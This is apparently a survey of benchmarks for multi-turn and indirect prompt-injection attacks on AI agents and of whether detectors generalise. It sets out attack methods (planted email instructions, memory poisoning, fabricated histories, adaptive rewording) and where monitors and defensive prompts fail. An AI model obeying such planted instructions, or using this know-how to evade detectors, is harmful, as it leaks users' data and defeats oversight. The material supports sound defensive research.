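# Benchmarks for multi-turn attacks on AI agents, and whether attack detectors generalise across agent frameworks and tools

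## How agents are attacked and what it means for a detector to generalise

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a mail client, a calendar or a payment service, and reading what they return. Anyone who can steer an agent can use those tools to send money or leak files. An attacker can do this by talking to the agent as its user, over one message or many, or by hiding instructions in material that the agent will read while it works for someone else. Researchers have built benchmarks that measure how often such attacks succeed, and detectors meant to catch them. Developers usually train and test a detector on one collection of attacks against one set of tools. A detector generalises if it still works for a company whose tools, tasks and attackers are different.

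One example can explain most of the terms. An office worker asks an assistant to summarise the morning's ten emails. The seventh is from a stranger and contains an instruction for the assistant to forward the contract in the third email to an outside address.

### The agent loop

The software around the model first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the tools the model may call, and the worker's request. The model then either replies or requests a tool call, such as `list_messages(today)`. It cannot run the call itself, so the software runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The model next requests `read_message(1)`, and the cycle repeats until it writes a summary. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this cycle in OpenAI's coding agent Codex, where each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous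 one. Once the assistant opens message seven, the stranger's line is therefore in the same text as the worker's request, and it stays there until the conversation gets too long and the software condenses it. The attack depends on the fact that language models do not reliably distinguish instructions from other content in that text.

The agent framework is the software that runs the loop, formats tool calls, keeps any memory and decides when to stop. The toolset is the set of tools available to the agent, with their names, arguments and output formats. A mail client with a `send_message` tool that returns JSON and one with a `dispatch` tool that returns plain text are different toolsets, though both send mail. Many authors call the framework a "harness" or "scaffold". *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from the model-sharing platform Hugging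 Face, says that such terms have no universally accepted definitions, and adds that one model can behave very differently depending on its prompts, tools, memory and loop. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the framework and the model together. An attack success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of framework and model.

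The framework can also keep a record of the run, called a trace. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) represents a trace as a sequence of steps (s₁, …, sₘ), where each step sₜ = (aₜ, uₜ, oₜ) contains a tool's name, its arguments and its result. In the example, step 1 lists the messages and step 8 opens message seven, so o₈ contains the planted line. If the attack works, a₉ is `forward_message` and u₉ contains the outside address.

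### Turns and steps

A turn is one exchange between a user and the agent, and a step is one tool call with its result. The email summary takes one turn and at least eleven steps, and Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also separates turns from steps. After each user message, the agent may call several tools before it replies, and the user never sees those calls.

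Other sources use "turn" more loosely. *CausalArmor* (2026) uses "turn" for the point at which a single tool result arrives and "step" for much the same thing. Anthropic describes agents as working over many turns when it means that they call tools repeatedly. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) refers to multi-turn agents when discussing runs that start from one user request and continue through several tool calls. Readers who see "multi-turn" in a title therefore have to check whether the attacker sends several messages or the agent just makes many tool calls. The difference matters because a good score on long runs of tool calls is no evidence of how a system would handle an attacker who tries a new argument after every refusal.

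### Attacks through the user, through tool output, and through both

In one kind of attack, the user is the attacker. For example, a temporary worker wants the salary file, but the office's shared assistant has a policy against sending it. Asking outright fails, so over several turns the worker asks which files exist, mentions a manager's approval, complains of a deadline, and finally requests "the file we discussed". *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes the general form of this attack for chatbots. At each turn, the attacker sends a prompt, and the model answers it using the history of all earlier prompts and replies. The early replies may be harmless, supplying only context or an innocent framing, and the attacker's aim can become clear several turns later. An adaptive attacker also uses earlier replies to choose the next prompt.

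Hashemi Rad and colleagues built multi-turn attacks against a retail agent. A simulated customer, who never sees the company's policy, works through an escalating series of tactics, such as claiming urgency, authority or prior approval. In one scenario, the customer tries to have a refund put on a new gift card and sent to an external email address without the required pre-approval. In one variant, the customer first completes an unrelated, honest task, to test whether a pleasant start weakens the agent's resistance. *STAC* (2025) instead chains tool calls that each look harmless but together cause damage. Attacks like these may contain no single message or call that a detector could flag.

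The email example, in which the worker is honest and the stranger is the attacker, is indirect prompt injection. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) contrasts this with direct injection, where the adversarial instructions are in the input given directly to the model. It says a planted instruction can change which tool the model selects, which arguments it supplies, and how it interprets earlier results. The attacker may not need an extra tool. *AttriGuard* (2026) points out that if the task is to summarise a document and publish the summary, altering what gets published is enough. Such attacks have worked on commercial products. In one case that Kale and Vishwanath cite, a single malicious email was enough to extract internal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, and the user did not have to click on anything.

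Most malicious emails fail to complete the attack. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) divides the attack into stages, using submissions to LLMail-Inject, a public Microsoft challenge in which people attacked an email assistant. Of 370,724 submissions in the challenge's first phase, 97.74% reached the assistant, 50.62% got past the defences, 11.11% triggered a tool call, and 0.814% succeeded in full, which required a tool call with the right destination and content.

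The third route combines the other two, with an early turn preparing a later one. *AgentSys* (2026) writes the context after round k as cₖ = cₖ₋₁ ⊕ τₖ, the old context with the new round appended, so an instruction that enters at round j remains in every later context. Imagine that the stranger's email says only that a supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant summarises the email without any problem. Two turns later, the worker asks for a draft payment to that supplier, and the assistant fills in the attacker's account number.

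If an agent's memory survives between sessions, weeks can pass between an attacker planting an instruction and the agent acting on it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an imported note tells an agent to name a firm called Harbor Clearing in future expense summaries. The agent stores this as a rule. Someone then removes the note, but in a later session the agent writes a routine summary that names Harbor Clearing instead of the proper recipient, Northstar Travel. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares immediate and delayed attacks on agents to two kinds of attack in web security, one where a malicious script acts when a page returns it and one where a site stores the script and serves it again later. Getting the text into memory seems to be the hard part, at least for the two coding agents tested in *Bad Memory*, Claude Code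 and Codex. Untrusted outside content rarely made them overwrite their own memory files, but instructions already in those files could influence later sessions. *MemHarmBench* makes it easier to get the text into memory, because the task that exposes the agent to the text explicitly asks it to adopt a workflow convention.

### What each kind of detector reads

A text detector takes one piece of text and returns a score. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, writes that the detector usually sits between the tools and the model, where it screens every tool output before it enters the prompt. If the detector raises an alarm, the framework drops the output or stops the task and asks a person. In the example, the detector receives message seven as the mail tool formats it, including the field names. It does not receive the worker's request or anything the assistant does afterwards.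 A miss lets the planted line into the prompt, and a false alarm keeps the worker's task from being completed. Liu reports that one published detector, PIGuard, assigned a score of 1.00 to a password tool's harmless confirmation, "Password updated."

A trained trace detector analyses the record of an agent's steps. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) trains a small network on each step's tool name, stated reasoning, arguments and result, together with information about the user's known contacts. The network gives a verdict on the whole trace and labels every step as benign, injection point, hijacked or failed injection. The contacts matter because forwarding a contract to a colleague and forwarding it to a thief are the same tool call with a different address. Other trace detectors use much less information. Abbasi and colleagues built one that uses ten numbers, including the count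 of steps and the average length of the tool results, and none of the email text. In their set-up the detector scores finished sessions, so an analyst would learn of the theft only after the contract had been sent.

A developer can also prompt a general language model to judge the agent's actions, without training it on labelled attacks. AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall toolkit, gives a model the user's request and the actions so far, and asks whether the latest action pursues a goal the user did not set. Abbasi and colleagues gave this judge tool names and arguments but no tool results, so it would receive a request for a summary and a call that forwards a contract to an outside address, but not message seven. The term "LLM judge" also covers the design Liu tested, which receives the user's request and one tool output but not the agent's actions.

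The last kind, a probe, uses the internal state of the agent's own model. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state or activations. Kale and Vishwanath take the hidden state at the last token before the agent's next reply and feed it to a linear classifier, which multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the products. This takes little extra compute because the model has already produced the numbers, so a team can use the probe as a first filter that passes suspicious cases to a slower check. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which customers of closed models don't have. The hidden state also reflects the whole conversation up to that point, so a probe can learn from many things besides the injection, including how far along the conversation is.

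The detectors' labels differ as much as their inputs. Suppose the assistant opens message seven and ignores the planted line. Under the labels used by Liu and by Kale and Vishwanath, a detector should still flag the tool output because it contains an injection. Pinjari and Saint-Germain count the trace as not compromised, so flagging it would be a false positive. Recall figures for the two kinds of detector therefore should not be ranked together.

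### The measures

Attack success rate describes the agent. It is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as judged by the benchmark's own test. In an invented example, 100 of the office assistant's 1,000 sessions contain a planted instruction, and the assistant forwards the contract in 30 of those 100, so the attack success rate is 30%. The rate depends heavily on what counts as an attempt and as a success. Gadgil and colleagues divide by all trials, while Wang and colleagues divide only by the episodes in which the agent had already stored the attacker's rule and the later stage ran properly. Hashemi Rad and colleagues report a related figure, the attack-induced failure rate, which also counts cases where the agent resists the forbidden request but then fails to complete a permitted one.

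The remaining measures describe a detector. Most detectors output a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold the developer has chosen. The counts below, also invented, are for one detector at two thresholds.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Alarms among 100 attacked sessions | 80 | 50 |
| Alarms among 900 harmless sessions | 45 | 9 |
| Recall (attacks flagged ÷ all attacks) | 80% | 50% |
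| False-positive rate (harmless flagged ÷ all harmless) | 5% | 1% |
| Precision (attacks flagged ÷ all alarms) | 80 ÷ 125 = 64% | 50 ÷ 59 = 85% |

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. Precision also depends on how common attacks are, and falls when they make up less than the one in ten sessions assumed here. Recall over all attempted attacks can differ from recall over successful ones. If the detector flags 21 of the 30 sessions in which the contract was leaked, its recall over successful attacks is 70%.

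AUROC doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless item, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The table's sessions form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one attacked and one harmless session. If the attacked session has the higher score in 84,600 of them, the AUROC is 0.94. This doesn't show whether anyone can find a good threshold in advance. Some ways of setting a threshold are also more realistic than others. Abbasi and colleagues fix theirs on training data. Liu picks the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate on the test set itself, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

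A detector's false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per output or per task. Suppose a text detector wrongly flags 5% of harmless emails, and an assistant has to read ten emails to write a summary. If the errors are independent, the detector raises at least one false alarm in 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless summaries. Liu therefore also reports the share of tasks in which the detector flags any harmless output.

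### Six claims inside "it generalises"

A held-out test evaluates a detector on something excluded from its training. The claim a result supports depends on what the experimenter held out.

| Claim | What changes | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The user's request | The worker asks for replies instead of a summary, with the same mail tools |
| New tools | Tool names, arguments, output formats | The office switches to another mail client |
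| New domain | The subject matter and its data | The developer reuses the detector for a banking assistant |
| New framework or trace format | The software that runs the loop and writes the log | The new log omits the agent's stated reasoning |
| New benchmark | The whole dataset, often including the meaning of its labels | Another research group supplies the inboxes and the attacks |
| New attacker | How the attacker writes, adapts or gets in | The stranger learns that the first email failed and rewords it |

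A detector can pass the test in one row without being tested on the next. Pinjari and Saint-Germain shared no task template between training and test, which supports a claim about new tasks. But Abbasi and colleagues observe that all the tasks of a domain in that dataset use one toolset, so every tool in the test had already appeared in training. Tool coverage, their term for the share of test tool calls that use a tool seen in training, was therefore 100%. A detector could rely heavily on tool names and still do well. In Abbasi and colleagues' own experiments on the same data, new tasks reduced the detectors' performance only slightly, while new tools changed which detector performed best.

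Some of these changes are hard to test separately. Holding out a domain in that dataset also removes all of the domain's tools, so a drop in performance could come from either change. To isolate the effect of the tools, Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names at test time and kept the domain the same. Testing on a second benchmark usually changes the tools, the attack texts, how the traces were produced and the definition of a successful attack all at once. Failure there is a serious warning to anyone planning to deploy the detector, but it does little to identify the cause. Kale and Vishwanath's test on "new applications" falls between these cases. It holds out the tools, data and tasks together, but the training and test halves both come from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated workplace, banking, Slack and travel tasks, and share its attack templates.

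Static datasets cannot cover the attacker's row. Liu used only the fixed attacks that ship with public benchmarks, and so calls the measured detection rates upper bounds. This row also includes changes in the route by which an attack reaches the agent. A text detector that screens only tool outputs never receives the temp's messages about the salary file, however well it handles the stranger's email.

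Within any row, a detector can still rank attacks above harmless cases even when its threshold no longer separates them. Kale and Vishwanath's retrained probes gave lower scores overall in new applications. At the default threshold they missed many attacks written as plain text, although they still tended to rank those attacks above matching harmless cases. Anyone claiming that a detector generalises therefore needs to specify the measure as well as the held-out condition.

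Published evaluations test these claims unevenly. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven studies that evaluated detectors on agent traces, which they found through targeted searches rather than a systematic review. Eight tested a limited shift, such as unseen tasks or unseen kinds of anomaly, and three tested none. Five reported a partial test on data from a second benchmark or source, and the other six reported no such test. None reported tool coverage for every split of its data, and only one evaluated adaptive attackers.

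## Benchmarks in which an attack unfolds against a running agent

Later studies of attacks on agents often reuse the tasks and tools of AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), and sometimes its way of deciding whether an attack worked. AgentDojo has four suites (office work, banking, Slack and travel), each with its own tools and simulated data. The office suite, for instance, has an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive. The environment is stateful, meaning that a tool call can change the data that later calls read. If the agent sends an email, that email stays in the sent folder for the rest of the run.

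A test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. In the earlier email example, the worker wants a summary and the stranger wants a copy of the contract. The test software would load a fresh inbox, write the stranger's text into message seven and pass the worker's request to the agent. Once the agent stops, one function checks whether it completed the worker's task, and another checks whether it reached the attacker's goal. Both rely mainly on the final state of the data, so the result is the same whether the agent forwarded the contract at step 9 or step 30. AgentDojo also includes a correct sequence of tool calls for each task, which shows that the task is possible with the tools provided. The sequence also shows which messages and files an agent is likely to open, so an attack can be placed there.

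AgentDojo has 97 user tasks and 629 security test cases, according to *AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The tasks are short by current standards. *ToolHazard* (Mou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 4.19 steps per task, with 18.5 tools to choose from.

STAC and AgentLAB, both described below, run many of their attacks in SHADE-Arena, which extends AgentDojo with more complicated tasks. Both also use simpler environments from Agent-SafetyBench. Their toolsets therefore overlap, so agreement between their results is weaker evidence about other tools than agreement between unrelated benchmarks would be.

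### Long runs with a fixed attack

InjecAgent (Zhan et al., 2024) is another early benchmark for indirect prompt injection. *AgentRedBench* (Dingeto and Leeney, 2026) describes it as measuring success against static attack templates over a curated set of tools. AgentDojo lets researchers add their own attacks, but its best-known attack is also a template. It is a message, supposedly from the user, that tells the agent to do something else before the real task.

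In this kind of test, the attacker acts only once, before the run begins, however long the task is. A longer task gives the agent more opportunities to find the attacker's text and act on it, and more work to keep track of.

ToolHazard-Bench, built by Mou and colleagues, has long tasks and fixed attacks. Its 87 tasks average 15.56 steps, almost four times AgentDojo's figure. They run in 28 simulated environments with about 18 tools each, 512 in total, so an agent faces roughly as many tools at once as in AgentDojo. Language models wrote the environments as working Python programs. An attacking model then searched for places to plant text, which had to be free-text fields that one tool can write to, another can read, and the agent reads during its ordinary task.

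The attacking model wraps its instruction in one of six templates. The "multi-turn" template puts the instruction in a short imitation dialogue, in which an assistant appears to have already agreed to set the user's task aside. The attacking model appends the whole dialogue to one field before the run, and the agent reads it in a tool result. Nobody replies to the agent afterwards, so there is no real exchange. With this template, the attack success rate was 33.4% on GPT-5 and 58.0% on GPT-4.1. Four of the other five templates had higher success rates on GPT-5.

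Scoring in ToolHazard-Bench is again based on the final state, with one difference from a simple yes or no. A model breaks the attacker's task into K conditions and writes a check function for each, and the score is the share of checks that the final state passes:

Score = (1/K) Σₖ 1[fₖ(S_final) = 1]

An attack that meets two of four conditions therefore adds half a success to the average. Mou and colleagues also found that attacks worked better when the agent met them earlier in the run, when they sat in a later field of a tool's response, and when they appeared in free text rather than a structured format such as JSON. These findings are relevant to any claim about new toolsets, because two mail clients can differ in field order and output format.

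An attacker can also adapt between runs, without taking extra turns in the conversation. In Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark, a model gets up to five attempts and writes a new injection for each, using a judge's feedback on earlier failures. Each attempt is a separate run with one planted attack and one user request. Repeated attempts raised success by 13.6 percentage points over a single attempt, and adapting the text added another 8.3. With 96 cases, the interval around the second figure runs from −4 to +21, so the benefit of adapting the text is uncertain in this benchmark.

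### Scripts of user messages

In *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the user is the attacker. Its benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, starts from 365 harmful tasks that a user could request in one message, most of them from earlier benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote each task as a sequence of two to seven messages (3.19 on average) with the same harmful outcome. About 70% of the sequences hide the task by having later messages refer to it without stating it. The rest split it into parts that look ordinary on their own.

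Each sequence is scripted, so the attacker does not reword messages in response to the agent. A refusal at any turn counts as a refusal of the whole task. The agents ran in OpenHands, an open-source agent framework, with working tools for files, a web browser, a PostgreSQL database, the note-taking service Notion and a terminal. GPT-4.1 then classified each trace as a completed task, a refusal or a failure for some other reason. Human reviewers checked a sample of the runs it had marked as completed and agreed with about 94% of those labels.

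Across six models, attack success was on average 16 points higher with the scripts than with the single messages. The increase was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which went from about 45% to 72%. GPT-5.2 rose by 14.2 points to 51%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 8.8 points to 89%. Claude's refusals fell by 28.1 points, enough to account for its whole increase. DeepSeek's refusals fell by only 6.0 points, so some of its additional successes probably came from tasks that it had attempted but failed to complete with the single messages.

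Li and colleagues also varied the number of turns on 70 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one version, a model spread the harmful task over five to ten turns. In the other, unrelated simple tasks were inserted between the original messages. Attacks succeeded more often in both versions, but the increase was larger when the harmful task was spread out. Some of the effect of a long conversation therefore seems to come from length alone.

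This is fairly good evidence that splitting a request weakens refusals, since the harmful goal, the tools and the framework stay the same. It is weaker evidence of how often a determined attacker would succeed, because such an attacker would notice a refusal and try something else.

### Attackers who respond to the agent

In STAC (Sequential Tool Attack Chaining), the attacker responds to the agent only near the end of the attack. One model plans a chain of two to six tool calls in which only the last is harmful. For example, a series of routine file-management requests could end by destroying the only remaining copy of a document. A second model runs each call in the environment and repairs those that fail. A third writes user messages that would plausibly lead to the early calls. The test software gives the agent these messages, calls and results as its conversation history, although the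 agent never made those calls. A planning model then talks to the agent for up to three live turns, changing its request in response to the agent's replies.

*STAC* argues that an attacker could produce the fabricated history, for instance by taking over an account or using a framework that accepts old message logs. This is plausible, but it assumes the attacker can do more than the temporary worker in the earlier example, who would have to persuade the agent at every step instead of starting from a history in which it had already cooperated.

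Across 483 cases and eight models, none newer than 2025, the attacks succeeded 80.0% of the time on average after the first live turn and 91.2% after the third. GPT-4.1 planned the attacks and also judged whether the agent had fully reached the goal. On the 390 cases set in SHADE-Arena, the success rate was 95.1%, compared with 72.8% for a single message that asked for the same final result without the history. *STAC* attributes this gap to the history, but the full attack also had up to two more attempts, so the 22-point difference combines both effects. The 72.8% rate also shows that many of these final requests succeeded without the history.

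Success was much lower when the attacker knew less. In a test with live file and browser servers, the attacker could see descriptions of the tools but had to discover the data by using them. The full method succeeded in 35.5% of cases, compared with 12.5% when the planner improvised without a prepared chain. There were only 32 matched tasks, and the tools changed along with the attacker's knowledge. Still, 35.5% is probably a better guide to what an outsider could achieve than 95.1%.

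The same team applied MT-AgentRisk's rewriting method to SHADE-Arena and measured a 53.2% attack success rate. It argues that the rewritten steps can still look harmful, and its judge rated 27.4% of the MT-AgentRisk prompts as harmful-looking, compared with none of STAC's. It also argues that a model planning from tool documentation alone will sometimes request calls that do not work. Running the planned calls before using them is a clear improvement, but the comparison deserves some caution because the team developed one of the methods and used its own judge.

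AgentLAB has the widest range of attacks, with 644 test cases in 28 environments. In two of its five attack types, the user is the attacker. Intent hijacking uses a persona and a gradually developed story to persuade the agent to do something it would refuse if asked directly. Tool chaining follows STAC's approach but rewrites failed prompts more. The other three types reach the agent through its environment. Objective drifting places persuasive text in the pages an agent reads, such as product descriptions that encourage a shopping agent to forget about low prices. Task injection leads the agent to the attacker's task through intermediate actions that seem to belong to the user's task. Memory poisoning puts false user preferences in the agent's long-term memory, where they can later make a risky request look normal.

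Most of these combine a planning model, an attacking model and a judge model. The table gives Jiang and colleagues' success rates in percent, with the maximum number of attack turns in each heading.

| Agent's model | Intent hijacking (7) | Tool chaining (20) | Objective drifting (15) | Task injection (5) | Memory poisoning (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1 | 96.3 | 92.2 | 93.1 | 48.0 |
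| Llama-3.1 | 53.3 | 90.4 | 67.4 | 86.6 | 34.6 |
| GPT-4o | 74.0 | 94.1 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8 | 94.6 | 73.7 | 21.5 | 51.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2 | 95.9 | 15.8 | 43.1 | 67.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2 | 73.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 38.8 |

The paper gives GPT-5.1 an overall rate of 69.9% and uses it to argue that even frontier models are highly vulnerable. That rate looks like an error, because the five figures for GPT-5.1 average 60.2% and every other model's overall rate is the plain average of its row. After correction, GPT-5.1 falls below Llama-3.1, but the order of the models stays nearly the same. The differences within a row are more informative than its average. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every task injection but carried out nearly three quarters of the tool chains.

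"Turn" has different meanings in this table. For intent hijacking and tool chaining, a turn is a user message. In the worked example of task injection, the user makes one request, and the "turns" are successive tool results that contain planted text (steps, in this report's terms). The attacker adapts by rerunning the agent, reading its tool calls and reasoning, and rewriting whichever piece of text failed.

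Jiang and colleagues compared this kind of task injection with AgentDojo's single-message template. The success rate rose from 62.5% to 79.9% on GPT-4o and from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1. It barely changed on Gemini 3 Flash and stayed at zero on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The new attack has more pieces of text, but it also has feedback, repeated attempts and examples of earlier successes to copy. In separate experiments with GPT-4o and Qwen-3, the success rate rose steeply with more turns and gradually with more rewriting. This suggests that the number of turns matters, at least for those two models.

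### A new conversation for every attempt

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gives an attacker up to 15 rounds to learn how to defeat a defending model. The attacker sees its earlier inputs, the defender's replies and feedback from the scoring code, while the defender sees only its instructions and the latest input. In one of the 21 scenarios, the defender reviews conference submissions and has to apply a score threshold, and the attacker controls the text of an author's rebuttal.

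This design represents an attacker who opens a new session for each attempt and keeps notes between them. In the email example, the stranger would send a different email every morning, and the assistant would summarise each inbox without remembering the previous day. The stranger would also need to see how the assistant responded, which is unlikely to be possible in many products. By the definitions used here, 15 rounds are 15 single-turn attacks, because each round is a separate conversation.

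In the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked every model, including itself, five times per scenario, for a total of 945 contests. In the first round, the success rate was 0.0% against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1.0% against Gemini. By round 15, it was 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. Across all three targets, the rate was 3.7% after three rounds, 9.0% after ten and 11.4% after fifteen. It was still rising when the contests ended, so a higher round limit would have produced a higher headline figure.

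No tools run in this experiment. The defender fills in a structured answer, and code checks particular fields, for example to see whether a paper that should be rejected has an acceptance verdict. These checks count 108 successful attacks, while a broader search of the same answers for forbidden text counts 152.

A control experiment tested whether the attacker was learning or just getting more chances. Across three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but couldn't see the earlier ones succeeded in none. This is much stronger evidence for adaptation than Dingeto and Leeney's, though it comes from few contests, in scenarios the researchers selected.

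Jain and colleagues also gave the defender a memory. With the attacker's instructions unchanged, success fell from 31 of 54 contests (57.4%) to 17 of 54 (31.5%). A longer history helps the attacker in MT-AgentRisk and STAC, but the histories are different. STAC's shows an agent cooperating with reasonable requests, while the defender's memory in this experiment records repeated attempts to manipulate it. Memory seems to have made a large difference in only one of the three scenarios, extracting action items from a meeting transcript, where successes fell from 13 to 1. In the other two, they fell from 13 to 11 and stayed at 5.

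In a final experiment, the team turned attacks from an adaptive test into a fixed dataset by replaying 62 successful sequences exactly as recorded. The attacks worked again in 67.2% of trials against the model they had originally succeeded against, and in 11.8% against the other two. Transfer between models also depended heavily on which model the attacks were found against. Attacks found against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, whereas attacks found against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114. Anyone who tests a new model on an old collection of attacks can therefore get a low success rate largely because the attacks were written for a different model.

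### Defences over several turns

Li and colleagues developed a defence called ToolShield alongside MT-AgentRisk. When a developer adds a tool, the agent reads the documentation and works out which functions could do damage. It writes harmful test requests, some of them spread over several turns, and carries them out in a sandbox. It then turns the results into short written lessons, which the framework includes in the agent's context during real use. The model needs no further training.

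On MT-AgentRisk, ToolShield lowered attack success by 30 points on average, and from 72% to 22% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. With ToolShield, Claude refused none of 170 harmless tasks and completed 94.1% of them, compared with 95.3% without it. When four human experts who had not seen the benchmark's attack types split up 100 harmful tasks by hand, ToolShield lowered attack success against Claude from 93% to 18%. These attacks were also fixed scripts, so they test the defence against a new style of writing but not against an attacker who reacts to the agent.

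ToolShield's procedure is tool-agnostic, as the researchers say, because it needs only documentation and a sandbox. But the agent repeats the procedure for every new tool, so similar improvements on five toolsets do not show that lessons about one tool help with another. The researchers did test transfer between models. Lessons written by Claude reduced attacks on Gemini 3 Flash by 58 points, slightly more than the 53-point reduction from Gemini's own lessons.

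The researchers also compared defences on 100 of the attacks. LlamaFirewall, the Meta toolkit that includes AlignmentCheck, lowered the attack success rate by only about 3 percentage points. A separate monitor, also running Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked the trace against a safety policy at every step. It lowered the success rate against the Claude agent from 88% to 16%, almost the same as ToolShield's 15%. Combining the monitor with ToolShield lowered it to 7%. A monitor can evidently catch many of these attacks if it sees the full sequence and has suitable instructions, but it requires another model call per step.

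ToolShield was less effective against STAC than on MT-AgentRisk, even though it could learn from earlier attacks in the same environments. On GPT-4.1, 78.1% of attacks succeeded after the third live turn, compared with 93.4% without a defence. The two tests also differ in their model, environments and use of fabricated history, so the attacker's ability to adapt may explain only part of the weaker result.

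*STAC* does isolate the effect of additional turns for another defence, a prompt that tells the agent to weigh harms against benefits before each call. The prompt cut attack success on GPT-4.1 from 87.4% to 58.6% at the first live turn, but by the third it was back to 86.7%, less than seven points below the undefended rate. An evaluation that stopped after one turn would have greatly overstated the defence's usefulness. *STAC* also tests four defensive prompts on each of three other models, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Small and Llama-3.3-70B. In all twelve combinations of prompt and model, between 74.3% and 92.5% of attacks succeeded by the third turn.

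Giving the planner the exact text of the defensive prompt lowered its success rate by 7 to 10 points. The planner tried more obvious ways of getting around the rules instead of continuing the conversation naturally, and the agent was better at recognising these. A more skilful attacker might use the same information well. Success rates from automated attackers therefore depend on the attacking model too, and a low rate does not show that the agent is safe.

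Prompts can also help against one kind of attack but not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the prompt telling the defender to distrust later additions that contradict the original material. Across six scenarios, the attack success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9%. In two scenarios that depended on invented authority, the number of successful attacks fell from 23 in 90 contests to none. In a scenario about leaking another user's password, it stayed at 18 in 45.

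AgentLAB includes a text detector, a DeBERTa classifier fine-tuned to read tool outputs. Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single-turn attacks do not reliably stop long ones, but their results for this detector are mixed. It cut the success rate of task injection from 79.9% to 12.7% on GPT-4o and from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3. It was less effective against memory poisoning, where the rate fell from 63.3% to 31.6% on GPT-4o and from 48.0% to 41.2% on Qwen-3. An attack in several parts may still contain text that looks like an instruction, which a text detector can catch. A false preference written as a harmless note contains less for it to detect. However, the benchmark's metrics do not count false alarms, so a detector that flagged almost every tool output would also have scored well.

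The researchers tested Llama Guard, a classifier for harmful prompts, against attacks by the user. It barely reduced intent hijacking, from 74.0% to 71.0% on GPT-4o, but cut tool chaining from 94.1% to 64.7%.

### What "multi-turn" counts

In MT-AgentRisk, attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that use scripted messages succeed about 72% of the time. In AgentLAB, the success rate against the same model is 27.2% for intent hijacking, 73.3% for tool chaining and 0.0% for task injection. Attacks on GPT-4.1 succeed 93.4% of the time after three live turns of STAC and 58.0% of the time with ToolHazard-Bench's imitation dialogue. These rates cannot be averaged or used to show which attack is most dangerous, because the benchmarks count different events over different numbers of attempts, and their attackers know different things. Comparisons within one benchmark are safer if only one condition changes.

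| Benchmark | Who attacks | What "multi-turn" counts | Fixed or adaptive | Tools | How success is scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHazard-Bench, Mou and colleagues | Someone who can write to the agent's data | Lines of an imitation dialogue inside one tool result | Fixed before the run | 512 simulated tools in 28 environments | Code checks the final state and gives partial credit |
| MT-AgentRisk, Li and colleagues | The user | 2–7 user messages | Fixed script | Files, browser, database, Notion and terminal | A model judges the trace |
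| STAC, *STAC* | The user, with a fabricated history | Invented earlier turns, then up to 3 live ones | Adaptive in the live turns only | Mostly simulated, with a small live test | A model judges progress towards the goal |
| AgentLAB, user attacks, Jiang and colleagues | The user | Up to 7 or 20 user messages | Adaptive | Simulated tools in 28 environments, shared with the row below | A model compares the trace with recorded calls |
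| AgentLAB, environment attacks, Jiang and colleagues | Someone who can write to what the agent reads | Up to 5, 12 or 15 attack turns, which in task injection are tool results | Adaptive, partly by rerunning the agent | As above | As above, with purchases compared to a clean run for objective drifting |
| Adaptive Adversaries, Jain and colleagues | Someone who controls one input to the defender | Up to 15 separate conversations of one turn each | Adaptive between conversations | None run | Code checks the written answer |

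## Audits of whether benchmarks count attacks correctly

These success rates are reliable only if each benchmark counts its attacks correctly. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, Shaw (2026) inspected the data and test software of one indirect prompt injection benchmark and found four kinds of defect that each produced a believable but wrong number. Shaw does not name the benchmark, so readers cannot tell which published results are affected.

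One of Shaw's own scenarios shows what such software has to do. A user asks an agent to open a checklist for new vendors and confirm that each vendor is in the company database. A comment that an attacker hid in the checklist tells the agent to look up the vendors' bank accounts and email them to an outside address. The software has to write the comment into the file, supply a database that contains the vendors, and distinguish the attacker's query from the user's. The audited benchmark made errors in all three kinds of task and kept no records that would have exposed them.

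### Four defects in one benchmark

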